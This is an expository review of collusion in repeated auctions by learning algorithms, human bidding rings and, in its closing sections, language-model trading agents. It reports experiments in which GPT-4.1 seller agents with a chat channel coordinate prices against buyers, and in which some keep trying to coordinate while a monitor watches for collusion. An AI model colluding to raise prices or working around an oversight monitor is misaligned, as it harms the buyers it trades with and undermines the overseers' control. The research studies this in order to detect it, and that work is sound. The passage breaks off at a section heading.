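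A higher report makes the lie more profitable because the agent then makes fewer low bids in the early rounds, which gives the rival's agent less chance to learn that high bids are better. But if the rival also exaggerated and reported 20, a user who reported 30 would win at an average price of at least about 10 and lose money. There are many equilibria in which one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other's report is low enough to make this profitable. Kolumbus and Nisan see no natural way to predict which one users would reach.

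In a first-price auction, the agents' bids approach the second-highest reported limit, so the users in effect face a second-price auction. The user with a limit of 5 who reported 20 would win at about 7 and lose 2 per round. If the agents' bids settle and the bid steps are small, reporting the true limit is therefore a dominant strategy, apart from small gains from misreporting that vanish in the long run. This is not the case when the agents themselves bid in a second-price auction.

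This advantage may disappear when the auctioneer sells more than one item. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one. Two agents with equal limits raised their bids together until they reached about half the limit. At that point, an agent could do just as well by taking the lower slot for almost nothing, so the bids fell and then rose again. When the users reported their limits honestly, the auctioneer received 31% of the total value. But the users had an incentive to misreport. In equilibrium, one exaggerated as much as possible, the other reported 54% of its true limit, and the auctioneer received only 11%. These figures come from a formula that fits the simulations closely, but Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive it from the algorithm.

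### Limits redrawn every round

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies mean-based bidders who draw a new limit before each round. Each bidder keeps a separate set of averages for each possible limit, and all bidders start with a phase of purely random bids.

For the first-price auction, the theorem covers two bidders whose limits are uniformly distributed over an even number of equally spaced values, such as 1 to 10. After a long enough random phase, each bidder will, with high probability, bid half its limit, rounded up to the next permitted bid. For example, a bidder with a limit of 7 would bid 4.

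The table shows why the random phase favours this equilibrium. It gives the average gains of a bidder with a limit of 7, first against random bids from 1 to 10 and then against a rival that already bids half its own limit, rounded up.

| Bid | Gain against random bids | Gain against the equilibrium rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

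The rival's equilibrium bids are spread evenly over 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 10, which doubles the chance of winning with each of these bids but leaves their ranking unchanged. The hard part of the proof is showing that a bid of 4 remains the best while the rival changes from random bids to the equilibrium rule.

Feng and colleagues prove that bidders in second-price auctions learn to bid their limits. The result also holds for more than two bidders and for other distributions of limits, as long as no possible limit is too rare.

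The experiments tested the theory with *ε*-greedy learners that had ten possible limits. The share of random bids fell from 100% to 5% over 50,000 episodes of 100 auctions each. When the learners weren't bidding randomly, they followed the equilibrium rule exactly in both formats. The learners also converged in a first-price auction with three bidders.

Feng and colleagues then tried deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each bid. They used 100 possible limits and a discount factor of 0.99. Training lasted 400,000 steps, and the share of random bids fell from 100% to 2% over the first 200,000. These bidders also came close to equilibrium, even when their inputs included their previous limit, bid and result. The Q-learners that bid low in the 2022 first-price simulations had fixed limits and made far fewer random bids.

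### Adding randomness to a truthful auction

Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the different result for second-price auctions to the initial phase of random bids. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes the redrawn limits instead. If a bidder with a limit of 5 sometimes meets a rival with a limit of 4, it can learn that bidding 5 is worthwhile. When limits are fixed and the same bidder always wins, the loser cannot learn this.

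Aggarwal and colleagues show that the problem extends to nearly all deterministic auctions that are truthful, meaning that bidding the limit is a dominant strategy. If both bidders use multiplicative weights with the same learning rate, the loser ends up bidding too low on average. The outcome changes if the loser learns much faster than the winner. In a second-price auction, the loser then learns to bid its limit from the early rounds, when the winner still bids low. But the auctioneer can't count on this, because it does not choose the bidders' learning rates.

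The auctioneer can, however, add randomness. In a small share of rounds, it could pick one bidder at random, draw a price from 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5, and sell the item to that bidder at that price if the bid is high enough. A bidder with a limit of 5 that bids 4 misses a gain of 0.5 when the price is 4.5. If it bids 6, it loses 0.5 when the price is 5.5. Bidding 5 is then strictly better than any other bid, whatever the rival does, so a mean-based learner eventually learns to bid 5.

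These random rounds cost the auctioneer money, since the item may go to the weaker bidder or remain unsold, but they can be a very small share of a long series. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that such an auction can earn more than any second-price auction with a minimum price when bidders use these algorithms. If bidders instead bid their limits from the start, a second-price auction with a suitable minimum price would already be optimal in the same setting. The random rounds also remove almost all of the benefit of misreporting a limit to one's own agent.

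The benchmark for the auctioneer's revenue over a series of known length *T* is a second-price auction in which everyone bids truthfully. If the rules have to stay the same throughout, the total shortfall grows roughly as *T*^(3/4). If the auctioneer can start with a randomized auction and later switch to an ordinary second-price auction, it grows only as √*T*. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the shortfalls are about 32,000 and 1,000. The timing of the switch must not depend on the bids, or bidders could gain by influencing it.

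### Low regret with low prices

Low regret does not rule out collusion. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example of a first-price auction with two bidders who both have a limit of $1. In every round the two bidders bid the same amount, which is 0, 46, 64 or 73 cents equally often. The average price is 46 cents, less than half the competitive level, and each bidder gains an average of 27.1 cents per round. The table shows what a bidder would gain from the best fixed bids if the other bidder kept to the pattern.

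| Fixed bid (cents) | Share of rounds won | Average gain (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24.75 |
| 47 | 50% | 26.50 |
| 65 | 75% | 26.25 |
| 74 | 100% | 26.00 |

The bids change together, and neither bidder would gain by committing to one fixed bid in advance, so neither has any regret. Economists call this pattern a coarse correlated equilibrium. According to Feng and colleagues, earlier work by Feldman, Lucier and Nisan showed that the average price in such an equilibrium can be as low as about 26% of the second-highest limit, but no lower.

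Two programs could sustain the pattern by following a fixed schedule and switching to an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm if the other departs from it. Each would then have low regret against any rival. But someone would have to build the same schedule into both programs, so this is not evidence that independent learners would discover it.

Mean-based learners would abandon the schedule, because a fixed bid of 47 has a higher average gain than any of the four scheduled bids. Bidders with low swap regret would too, because they would gain by replacing every bid of 46 with 47.

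### Agents that avoid dominated actions

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, June 2026) studies the same question in a pricing game. Two sellers of similar products each set a price, and the cheaper one gets more buyers, but not all of them. Calvano and colleagues had found that Q-learning sellers in this kind of market typically captured about 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. When Nisan and Zerah simulated multiplicative weights and a similar algorithm for a million rounds, prices converged to the competitive level.

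Low regret alone does not guarantee competitive prices. In a simplified version of the game, production costs nothing, every buyer has to buy from one of the sellers, and the competitive price is 2. Nisan and Zerah prove that for any higher target price, some regret-minimising sellers will never charge less than the target.

The construction uses two prices, *L* and a much higher *H*. Both sellers charge *L* in a share *H*/(*L* + *H*) of rounds and *H* in the rest. With prices of 10 and 1,000, they charge 10 about 99% of the time and each earns 9.90 per buyer on average, compared with 1 at the competitive price. A seller that switched to a fixed price could undercut either *L* or *H*. A price of about 8 wins most buyers in every round but earns about 7.1. A price of about 993 wins almost all buyers in the rare expensive rounds and almost none in the others, and earns 9.82. Since no fixed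 price earns more than 9.90, neither seller has any regret.

Yet charging 1,000 is a clear mistake by another standard. A price of 993 would have earned more in every round so far, whether the rival charged 10 or 1,000. Nisan and Zerah call an agent domination-avoiding if it learns to almost never choose an action when some other action would have done better in nearly all past rounds. They prove that this class includes:

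- all mean-based algorithms, such as fictitious play and the fixed-rate version of multiplicative weights;
- multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate, even in versions that are not mean-based;
- all algorithms with low swap regret;
- versions of these algorithms that keep separate records for a finite number of situations, such as the rival's last price.

When such agents play any finite game against each other, they eventually almost never use actions that would be removed by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated ones. An action is strictly dominated if some other action earns more against everything the rivals might still do. In the pricing game, this elimination leaves only prices within two steps of the competitive price.

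This result need not apply to Q-learners, because they also value future profits. A Q-learner may accept a lower profit now if it has learned that cutting its price leads to a price war. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents could still collude.

The theorem is much less informative about auctions, even though it covers every finite game. In a first-price auction with limits of 7 and 5, and bids below the limit, it eliminates only the stronger bidder's bid of 6, which always earns less than a bid of 5. It doesn't eliminate a bid of 0, because bids of 0 and 1 both earn nothing against a bid of 2, and a bid of 5 earns less than a bid of 0 when the rival bids 0. None of the weaker bidder's bids is strictly dominated, since they all earn nothing against a bid of 5.

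The schedule of 0, 46, 64 and 73 cents also passes the test. For example, 47 is better than 46 only in the quarter of rounds in which the rival bids 46. 46 is better when the rival bids 0, and both bids lose when it bids 64 or 73. Each scheduled bid does at least as well as any given alternative in a substantial share of rounds, so two domination-avoiding agents could keep to the schedule. Ruling out such patterns in auctions requires a stronger property, such as being mean-based or having low swap regret.

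### Payments between learning agents

Even mean-based agents can end up with low prices if their users let them pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) models this in two stages. Each user first sets a rule for how much its agent will pay the other agents after each round, based on the bids. The agents then bid repeatedly and learn from their gains, including the payments.

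Suppose two bidders with limits of 7 and 5 compete in a first-price auction, and the stronger bidder's agent pays the weaker bidder's agent 3.1 whenever the weaker agent bids 0. Bidding 0 is then better for the weaker agent than any other bid, whatever the stronger agent does. If the stronger agent bids 1, for example, the weaker one could gain 3 by bidding 2, but it gets 3.1 by bidding 0. The stronger agent's best reply is to bid 1. After the payment, the stronger bidder keeps 2.9 per round instead of the competitive 2, the weaker one gets 3.1 instead of nothing, and the seller receives 1 instead of 5.

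In a second-price auction, a much smaller payment can be enough to get the weaker bidder to bid 0. Once the stronger bidder always bids above 5, the weaker one gains nothing from any bid, so a payment of 0.1 for bidding 0 makes that its best bid. The price then falls to 0, and the stronger bidder keeps 6.9 per round.

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in both formats, at least one user would benefit from introducing payments if nobody else used them. For second-price auctions with any number of bidders and unequal limits, they find equilibria in which the seller's revenue falls towards zero. With two bidders in a first-price auction, equilibrium revenue is low but positive. They assume that users keep their payment rules fixed long enough for the agents to adapt, and don't explain how users would reach an equilibrium.

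In the first-price example, the payment makes every bid except 0 strictly dominated for the weaker agent. Once that agent bids 0, every bid except 1 is strictly dominated for the stronger agent. By Nisan and Zerah's theorem, domination-avoiding agents would therefore learn these low bids, even though domination avoidance keeps prices competitive in the pricing game.

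## Bidding rings with and without messages

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who work together to keep the price down. If they know each other's limit prices, they need little more than a common plan and patience. If the limits are private, the ring also has to find out which member values the item most, and members may gain by lying about how much they value it.

### The patience needed with limits of 7 and 5

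Suppose two bidders know that their limits are 7 and 5, and they meet in a first-price auction with whole-number bids every round. If both bid 1 and a coin flip decides the winner, their average profits are 3 and 2 per round, compared with 2 and 0 if they compete. Each plans to bid 1 until either of them bids more, and to compete in every round after that.

Let *δ* again be the discount factor per round. If the stronger bidder bids 2, it gains 5 at once but only 2 in each later round. Bidding 1 is at least as good when

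3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), or *δ* ≥ 2/3.

The weaker bidder would gain 3 by bidding 2 but earn nothing afterwards, so it keeps to the plan if 2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3, or *δ* ≥ 1/3. The stronger bidder loses less from a return to competition, so it keeps to the plan only if the discount factor is at least 2/3, and the arrangement needs that higher value.

Sharing at a higher price requires more patient bidders. At a price of 2, the stronger bidder earns an average of 2.5 per round but could earn 4 in one round by bidding 3, so *δ* has to be at least 0.75. At a price of 3, it earns an average of 2, the same as under competition, so it has no reason to take part.

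In bid rotation, the bidders take turns to win at 1 instead. Their averages are still 3 and 2, but a bidder now has to sit through whole rounds without any chance of winning. When it is the weaker bidder's turn, the stronger one waits only if

6*δ*/(1 − *δ*²) ≥ 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which requires a *δ* of about 0.79. In the clock auction, 0.4 was enough for rotation at a price of 0, because the weaker bidder could respond at once. With sealed bids, the cheat gets the item cheaply before anyone can react.

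### What blind rotation costs the ring

Bidders can also take turns without knowing each other's limits, but the item then often goes to the one who values it less. Suppose two bidders draw new limits between 0 and 1 every round, and the ring always buys at 0. The higher of the two limits averages 2/3, while the limit of the bidder whose turn it is averages only 1/2. Taking turns this way therefore loses a quarter of the profit the ring could make.

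When limits change every round, bidders in a ring can also gain by trading wins, because a bidder that gives way in one round may have the higher limit in a later one. If limits never change, as with 7 and 5, each win for the bidder with the lower limit reduces the ring's total profit.

### Why a claim about one's limit is not credible

The ring could ask its members for their limits before each auction. Suppose each bidder's limit is 7 or 5 with equal probability, independently in every round. The bidder that reports the higher limit gets the item at a price of 1, and a coin flip breaks ties.

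A bidder with a limit of 5 that reports it truthfully wins only if its rival also reports 5 and it wins the coin toss, so its probability of winning is ¼. If it reports 7 instead, the probability is ¾. Winning gains it 4, so the lie raises its average gain by 2 and costs it nothing. Every bidder would therefore report 7, and the ring would learn nothing from the reports. Economists call messages that cost nothing and bind nobody cheap talk.

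Promises about bids have the same weakness in a single first-price auction. If two bidders with limits of 7 and 5 both promise to bid 1, either can do better by bidding 2. Agranov and Yariv (2017), in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, compare this with the second-price auction, where talk can help bidders more. Their two bidders have private limits drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The bidders can agree to pick one of them at random to bid 100 while the other bids 0. The winner then pays 0, and the loser has no reason to break the agreement because it could win only by paying 100.

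Agranov and Yariv show that under the first-price rule, no equilibrium with communication keeps the price below 25 for every combination of limits. If one did, some bidders with high limits would gain by bidding slightly more and winning for certain. Even in the second-price auction, the agreement at a price of 0 selects the winner without regard to the bidders' limits.

### Making reports truthful with future turns

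In a repeated auction, the ring can make a high report count against a bidder later. In the example with limits of 7 and 5, the ring could do this by adding one rule. If one bidder reports 7 and the other reports 5, the first gets the current item and the other gets the next one, whatever their limits are by then. They report again in the round after that. If the reports are equal, a coin toss decides who gets the item, and the loser has no claim to the next one.

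Reporting 7 instead of 5 raises a bidder's chance of winning now by ½. It also lowers the bidder's chance of being owed the next item by ½. At a price of 1, that item brings an average gain of 5, since the limit could be 7 or 5. If winning now would bring a gain of *g*, the benefit of reporting 7 is therefore

½(*g* − 5*δ*).

With a limit of 7, *g* is 6 and the benefit is always positive. With a limit of 5, *g* is 4 and the benefit is zero or negative if *δ* is at least 0.8. Bidders this patient therefore tell the truth under either limit. They claim the item when it is worth more to them than an average turn and give way when it is worth less.

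The threat of competition also has to stop a bidder from winning out of turn. Suppose *δ* is 0.8 and a bidder with a limit of 7 is supposed to let its rival win the current item. If it waits, it can expect later gains worth about 10.7 today. If it bids 2, it gains 5 now and about 3.5 from competitive bidding afterwards, so it waits.

The two bidders together gain 5.33 per round on average, compared with 5 under blind rotation and 5.5 if the bidder with the higher limit always won. They fall short of 5.5 because a third of the items go to repaying debts.

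### Four models of what a ring can do

Theorists have varied what ring members can say to each other, whether they can pay each other, and what they see after an auction. *Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) studied a single first-price auction. Three later papers studied repeated play: *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001), *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Aoyagi, 2003), and *Tacit collusion in repeated auctions* (Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, 2004).

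| Model | Messages before bidding | Side payments | What bidders learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee and McMillan, weak ring | Yes | No | Not needed, since the ring controls its members' bids |
| McAfee and McMillan, strong ring | Yes | Yes | Not needed, for the same reason |
| Athey and Bagwell | Yes, about costs | Not in the main model | Every price |
| Aoyagi | Yes, to a centre that tells members what to bid | No | Every bid, though the winner's identity is enough |
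| Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn | No | No | Only who won |

**One auction without side payments.** McAfee and McMillan prove that a weak ring can do no better than have its members submit identical bids. They all bid the minimum price, and the auctioneer picks the winner by lot, which is as wasteful as blind rotation. Aoyagi explains that even this works only for some distributions of limits. Identical bids are best if the probability of a limit above *v*, divided by the density at *v*, falls as *v* rises, as it does for evenly spread limits. If this ratio rises, the ring cannot improve on competition.

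**One auction with side payments.** A strong ring in effect auctions the item among its own members first. Suppose two members have limits spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each offers to pay the other for stepping aside. The member with the higher offer pays it and buys the item at 0. In equilibrium, each member offers a third of their limit. If the limits are 0.9 and 0.6, the stronger member pays the other 0.3 and gains 0.6.

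To see why a third is right, suppose a member with limit *v* offers *z*/3, as if its limit were *z*. If it raises *z* slightly, it also wins against a rival with a limit of about *z*. It then gains *v* − *z*/3 but forgoes the *z*/3 that this rival would have paid it. It also pays a third of the increase in *z* whenever it would have won anyway, which happens with probability *z*. The net effect is proportional to *v* − *z*, so the best choice is *z* = *v*. On average, each member earns 1/6 more than under competition, whatever its limit, and together they gain the 1/3 that the seller loses.

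This requires members to pay what they promised. In *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, Marshall and Marx describe a 1985 federal timber sale in which three American companies agreed that one of them, Astoria Plywood, would win and share the logs. Astoria won but never shared them. The head of one of the other companies became the government's main witness at the trial.

**Repeated play with reports.** Athey and Bagwell studied sellers whose costs are either high or low and change from round to round. A seller that gives way because its costs are high gets a larger share of later sales. The ring can provide that share in rounds when both sellers have the same cost, so the lower-cost seller never has to step aside. Patient sellers can then earn as much as if everyone's costs were known. In the example with limits of 7 and 5, the ring could similarly compensate a bidder by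 letting it win the next tie, instead of giving it the next item regardless of the bidders' limits.

Aoyagi allows limits to take any value in a range, so exact ties almost never occur. At first, the bidder that reports the higher limit buys at the minimum price. But each win may trigger a fixed number of rounds in which the other bidder has first claim on the item, and a higher winning report makes this more likely. The expected loss of future turns keeps bidders from exaggerating their limits.

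With two bidders and evenly spread limits, the ring's profits compare as follows, as shares of what it would earn if the higher limit always won at the minimum price:

| Minimum price | Competition | Identical bids | Aoyagi's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.3 | 69.6% | 84.8% | 92.6% |
| 0.5 | 79.9% | 90.0% | 94.9% |

With no minimum price, the scheme is an equilibrium if *δ* is at least 0.95. It falls short of 100% because the bidder with first claim sometimes has the lower limit. A later paper, *Efficient Collusion in Repeated Auctions with Communication* (Aoyagi, 2007), looks for conditions under which talking before each auction removes almost all of this loss.

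If the auctioneer publishes the winner's name and bid, the ring in Aoyagi's model can do nearly as well without talking, by using bids as messages. Each bidder could bid a hundredth of its competitive bid, so a bidder with a limit of 0.9 would bid 0.0045 and one with a limit of 0.4 would bid 0.002. The price stays close to 0, but the winning bid reveals the winner's limit. The bidders can then use a public lottery to decide whether the winner loses its claim on later items. If bids had to be whole numbers, they could not encode limits this way.

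**Repeated play when only the winner is known.** Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn's bidders cannot use such a code because they never see each other's bids. They can still discourage a bidder with a low limit from trying to win by reducing the future profit that recent winners can expect. This earns more than blind rotation, but a ring of a given size cannot earn all of the possible profit, however patient its bidders are. The shortfall shrinks as the ring grows.

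Even blind rotation requires the bidders to agree on who goes first. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* (2008) examines this problem for bidders who have never talked. They cannot collude at all unless their strategies can distinguish between individual rivals. Even then, the lack of communication limits what impatient bidders can achieve, though sufficiently patient ones can overcome it.

### Which auctions are easiest to rig

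A ring rarely includes every bidder. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) studies rings that face at least one outsider. Before the auction, members report their limit prices to a centre and settle their side payments. The centre either recommends their bids or controls them. The auctioneer announces nothing after the auction.

Suppose the ring members have limits of 7 and 5, and an outsider has a limit of 3. In a second-price auction, the member with the limit of 7 bids 7 and pays 3 instead of 5. The other member would lose 2 if it outbid its partner, so a recommendation to stay out is enough. In a first-price auction, the stronger member profits from the ring only by lowering its bid. If it bids 3 to beat an outsider's bid of 2, its partner can bid 4 and gain 1.

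Marshall and Marx prove that a ring that can only recommend bids can keep all but its strongest member from competing in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. A ring that controls its members' bids can do this in both, provided that every member gains from joining. In a first-price auction, however, this control fails if members can also bid through someone else.

If a ring in a first-price auction can only recommend bids, it must sometimes tell two members to bid almost the same amount. The top bid keeps the other members from competing, and the bid just below it keeps the top bidder from offering less. Marshall and Marx suggest looking for such pairs, especially among losing bids, because competition between bidders who know each other's limits would bring only the two highest bids close together. In 434 timber auctions held by the US Forest Service, they found 43 with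 two bids within 1% of each other and at least 20% above the minimum price. They regard this as a reason to investigate, not as proof of collusion.

Announcing the winner makes first-price auctions easier to rig, because the ring can then punish a member that wins out of turn. Marshall and Marx therefore recommend first-price auctions and, where possible, secret results. Secrecy also helps against low pooled bids, which patient bidders can make without colluding.

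Their later paper compares ascending and second-price auctions when the ring can collect money only from a member that wins. If registration is public and the auctioneer reveals the winner, the ring can hold the price as low as the outsiders' bids allow. But if bidders can register under several secret identities, a member can win under one that the ring doesn't know and avoid paying the ring. A second-price auction then resists perfect collusion, and so does an ascending auction that hides who is bidding. Showing the current high bidder can undo the ascending auction's protection.

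### Experiments with people who could talk

In theory, letting bidders pay each other voluntarily after a single auction should have no effect, because a winner who cares only about money would pay nothing. Agranov and Yariv tested this with 388 people at the University of California, Irvine. In each round, two people bid for one item, with private limits drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 cents. The computer randomly re-paired them each round, and most sessions had ten rounds.

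Agranov and Yariv ran three treatments with both first-price and second-price auctions, using different people each time. In the first treatment, people bid without communicating. In the second, they could exchange any messages they liked after seeing their own limits and before submitting sealed bids. In the third, they could also send each other money once they knew the result, but could not commit to this in advance.

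The table gives average prices in rounds 6 to 10, and how often the price was 2 cents or less. The equilibrium without talking predicts an average of 33 cents in both formats, but people bid more than that.

| What bidders could do | First-price: average price | First-price: 2 cents or less | Second-price: average price | Second-price: 2 cents or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bid | 50 | 0% | 48 | 2% |
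| Talk | 36 | 14% | 29 | 23% |
| Talk and send money | 9 | 71% | 8 | 79% |

Talk alone lowered prices, but rarely to the minimum. Only 46% of first-price pairs and 36% of second-price pairs said anything about limits, bids or strategy. Most stated limits were true, but people often misstated their intended bids. When they lied about their limits, they usually understated them, which could lead a rival to bid less.

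In first-price auctions, talk about the auction also led to worse allocations. The bidder with the higher limit won 75% of the time after such a conversation, compared with 93% when the pair had said nothing. Agranov and Yariv infer that people often did not trust what they heard.

When people could send money, they talked much more and lied less about bids. The table shows how honest they were in that treatment, counting statements within 2 cents of the truth as honest.

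| | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Stated a limit | 87% | 87% |
| Lied, of those who did | 34% | 31% |
| Stated an intended bid | 73% | 54% |
| Bid something else, of those who did | 8% | 17% |

Most pairs agreed that the person with the higher limit should win at a low price and then share the gain. When the price was 2 cents or less, 85% of winners in first-price auctions and 77% in second-price auctions sent the loser more than 2 cents. At higher prices, only 17% and 6% did. Winners who paid the loser gave an average of 44% of the gain, and the most common share was exactly half.

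An equal split gives both people a reason to be honest about their limits. With limits of 70 and 50 and a price near 0, each gets about 35 if the person with the higher limit wins. If the person with the lower limit lies and wins, each gets only about 25. But if winners kept 60%, the person with the limit of 50 would get about 28 by being honest and 30 by lying to win. The result therefore depends on a fairness norm that standard theory leaves out. Bidders who only maximize their own profit would have no reason to follow that norm in a single auction.

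Winners do not seem to have paid because they hoped to meet the same bidders again. In the last round, more than 80% of first-price winners and about 70% of second-price winners still paid after a low price. In extra sessions where nobody met the same person twice, prices fell to the minimum in 90% of first-price and 50% of second-price auctions with payments. But each of these figures comes from a single session with 12 people.

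The ring allocated items about as well as competition did. When people could talk and send each other money, the person with the higher limit won 87% of first-price and 84% of second-price auctions. This may not hold when part of the item's value is common to all bidders. Noussair and Seres (2017) tested such a case in second-price auctions in *The Effect of Collusion on Efficiency in Experimental Auctions*. Most participants joined rings when they could, and the items then went to the wrong bidder more often.

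Agranov and Yariv also kept some pairs together for repeated auctions, with new limits each round and a 10% chance that the game would end after any round. Paired bidders could not send each other money. In first-price auctions, the average price was 52 cents when bidders could not talk and 33 cents when they could. In second-price auctions, it was 38 cents without talk and 14 cents with it. Each treatment had only 12 to 15 pairs.

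Many of the conversations were about taking turns. Over ten rounds, the winner changed almost six times on average, compared with 4.5 expected by chance, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly. As theory predicts for blind rotation, taking turns kept prices down but made the allocation less efficient. When repeated bidders could talk, the one with the higher limit won only 77% of first-price and 63% of second-price auctions.

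## Language-model traders with a chat channel

Prices fell in Agranov and Yariv's laboratory auctions when people could talk before bidding. Experimenters have since given language models a chat channel in markets where both buyers and sellers compete. The sellers were told only to maximize profit, and they soon proposed minimum prices to each other. It is less clear whether they kept to these minimums or earned more because of them.

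### Private limits on both sides

In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices, or asks, for units of the same good. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran a small double auction with language models as the traders. Four buyers had limits of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each trader could trade one unit per period and knew only its own limit or cost. At any price between 65 and 70, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell, so every price in this range is competitive. The three trades bring a total gain of 120, the most this market can produce.

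In a sealed-bid double auction, the auctioneer pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on, as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) uses language models as traders in a version where each pair trades at the midpoint of its bid and ask. If everyone in Chupilkin's market stated their true limit, the seller with a cost of 30 would be paired with the buyer with a limit of 100 and receive 65. If that seller asked 60 instead, it would be paired with the buyer with a limit of 90 and receive 75. Sellers therefore gain by asking more than their cost, and buyers by bidding less than their limit, as in a first-price auction. If both sides do this too much, bids fall below asks and worthwhile trades don't happen.

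In a continuous double auction, offers stay open and a trade happens as soon as a bid and an ask meet. Most stock exchanges work this way.

Suppose Chupilkin's sellers agree to charge 89. Only the buyers with limits of 100 and 90 can pay that. If the sellers with costs of 30 and 45 make both sales, they gain 103 together, instead of about 60 at a competitive price. But the sellers with costs of 65 and 85 sell nothing, and either could profit by asking 88. To sustain the agreement, the sellers have to give those two a turn, and the buyers must not hold out for a lower price.

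### Learning from notes

Like the language-model bidders in earlier sections, these agents learn only from the text in their prompts, and the models do not change. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), each agent can add a short memory after every round and rewrite a strategy "scratchpad" of up to 250 words. An agent can therefore change its whole plan after a single round, whereas a Q-learner's estimates change slowly.

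The contents of the prompt can affect where prices settle. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers that set prices without a chat channel. Agents that read the raw history of all prices and named one price per round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents read a summary of their own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose probabilities for a range of prices. They moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine how a firm deploys a model, as well as the model and its instructions.

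### Five sellers who can message each other

Agrawal and colleagues' market had five buyers, each with a limit price of $100, and five sellers, each with a cost of $80. Each agent represented a company trading an unspecified metal and could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The agents saw all open bids and asks, but trades took place only at the end of each round, at the midpoint between the bid and the ask.

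In the basic version, all the agents were copies of GPT-4.1. Each seller could send the other sellers one message per round, which they received before the next round. Buyers had no such channel. The prompt didn't suggest collusion, though Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take a sellers-only channel as a hint. They ran ten sessions with the channel and ten without it.

With chat, sellers kept asking for more than $90 on average, and their asks became more alike over time. Without it, they stopped asking for more than $90 after about ten rounds. The table also covers two variations, described below, in which sellers were pressured by their company or had their messages monitored. Agrawal and colleagues don't report the number of trades, so the last column gives a rough estimate, calculated by dividing total profit by the average gain per trade.

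| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Implied trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Chat | $90.52 | $451 | 45 |
| Chat and monitoring | $86.24 | $365 | 60 |
| Chat and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 25 |
| Chat, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 30 |

Sellers who could talk got about $2.80 more per lot but earned less in total, apparently because they sold far fewer lots. Both differences are uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals with and without chat overlap. For price, they run from $88.06 to $92.87 with chat and from $86.18 to $89.69 without it. Sellers with chat did better towards the end of the session, when buyers accepted more of their high asks. If all 150 possible trades had taken place at $90, the sellers would have earned $1,500.

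### Is $90 the competitive price?

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between the sellers' $80 cost and the buyers' $100 limit, as the competitive price, and count anything above it as a sign of collusion. But with five buyers and five sellers, supply equals demand at every price between $80 and $100. If every buyer bids $96 and every seller asks $96, all ten trade, and a seller gains nothing by undercutting because it already sells its one lot. If the buyers stay at $84 and the sellers at $96, nobody trades.

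This makes the market more like bargaining between two groups than competition among sellers. A price of $96 shows that the buyers conceded, which could happen without any agreement among the sellers. Comparing sessions with and without chat gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark.

The measure of coordination has a different weakness. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's plans and notes, but not its messages, and rated the seller's intention to coordinate from 1 to 4. The ratings were significantly higher when sellers could chat. They were also very consistent, with a standard measure of agreement at 0.95 out of 1 when the model rated 500 rounds ten times each. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, and the notes often mentioned the chat. One seller's scratchpad, for example, recorded that messages had confirmed "a unified front". Chat could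 therefore raise the rating even if it had no effect on what the seller charged.

### Pressure, monitoring and mixed sellers

Agrawal and colleagues put sellers under pressure by adding a message in which the company's chief executive warned that management was tracking the average price of closed trades and would decommission the agent if its margins weren't healthy. Coordination ratings were high from the first round, and prices rose to about $96. The threat penalized cheap sales but not a failure to sell, so a seller acting alone also had reason to hold out. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may simply have become more reluctant to lower their prices.

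In the monitoring condition, the prompt warned sellers that an overseer was checking their messages for collusion, and the market restricted their messages if the overseer found a serious case. Coordination ratings and prices fell, and asks became less alike, although some sellers kept trying to coordinate. When the executive's message was also present, monitoring made almost no difference to the price.

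Agrawal and colleagues also compared groups of sellers, all with chat, in markets where some buyers ran on GPT-4.1 and others on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Implied trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 | 55 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude | $89.37 | $638 | 70 |
| Five Claude | $88.63 | $536 | 60 |

Claude sellers coordinated less than GPT-4.1 sellers and lowered their asks more readily to make a sale. The mixed group had the highest profit, though again the intervals overlap. GPT-4.1 sellers with chat earned $603 here and $451 in the basic version, where all the buyers were also GPT-4.1. The buyers may therefore affect the sellers' profit as much as the chat does.

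### Price floors and turns in an eight-round market

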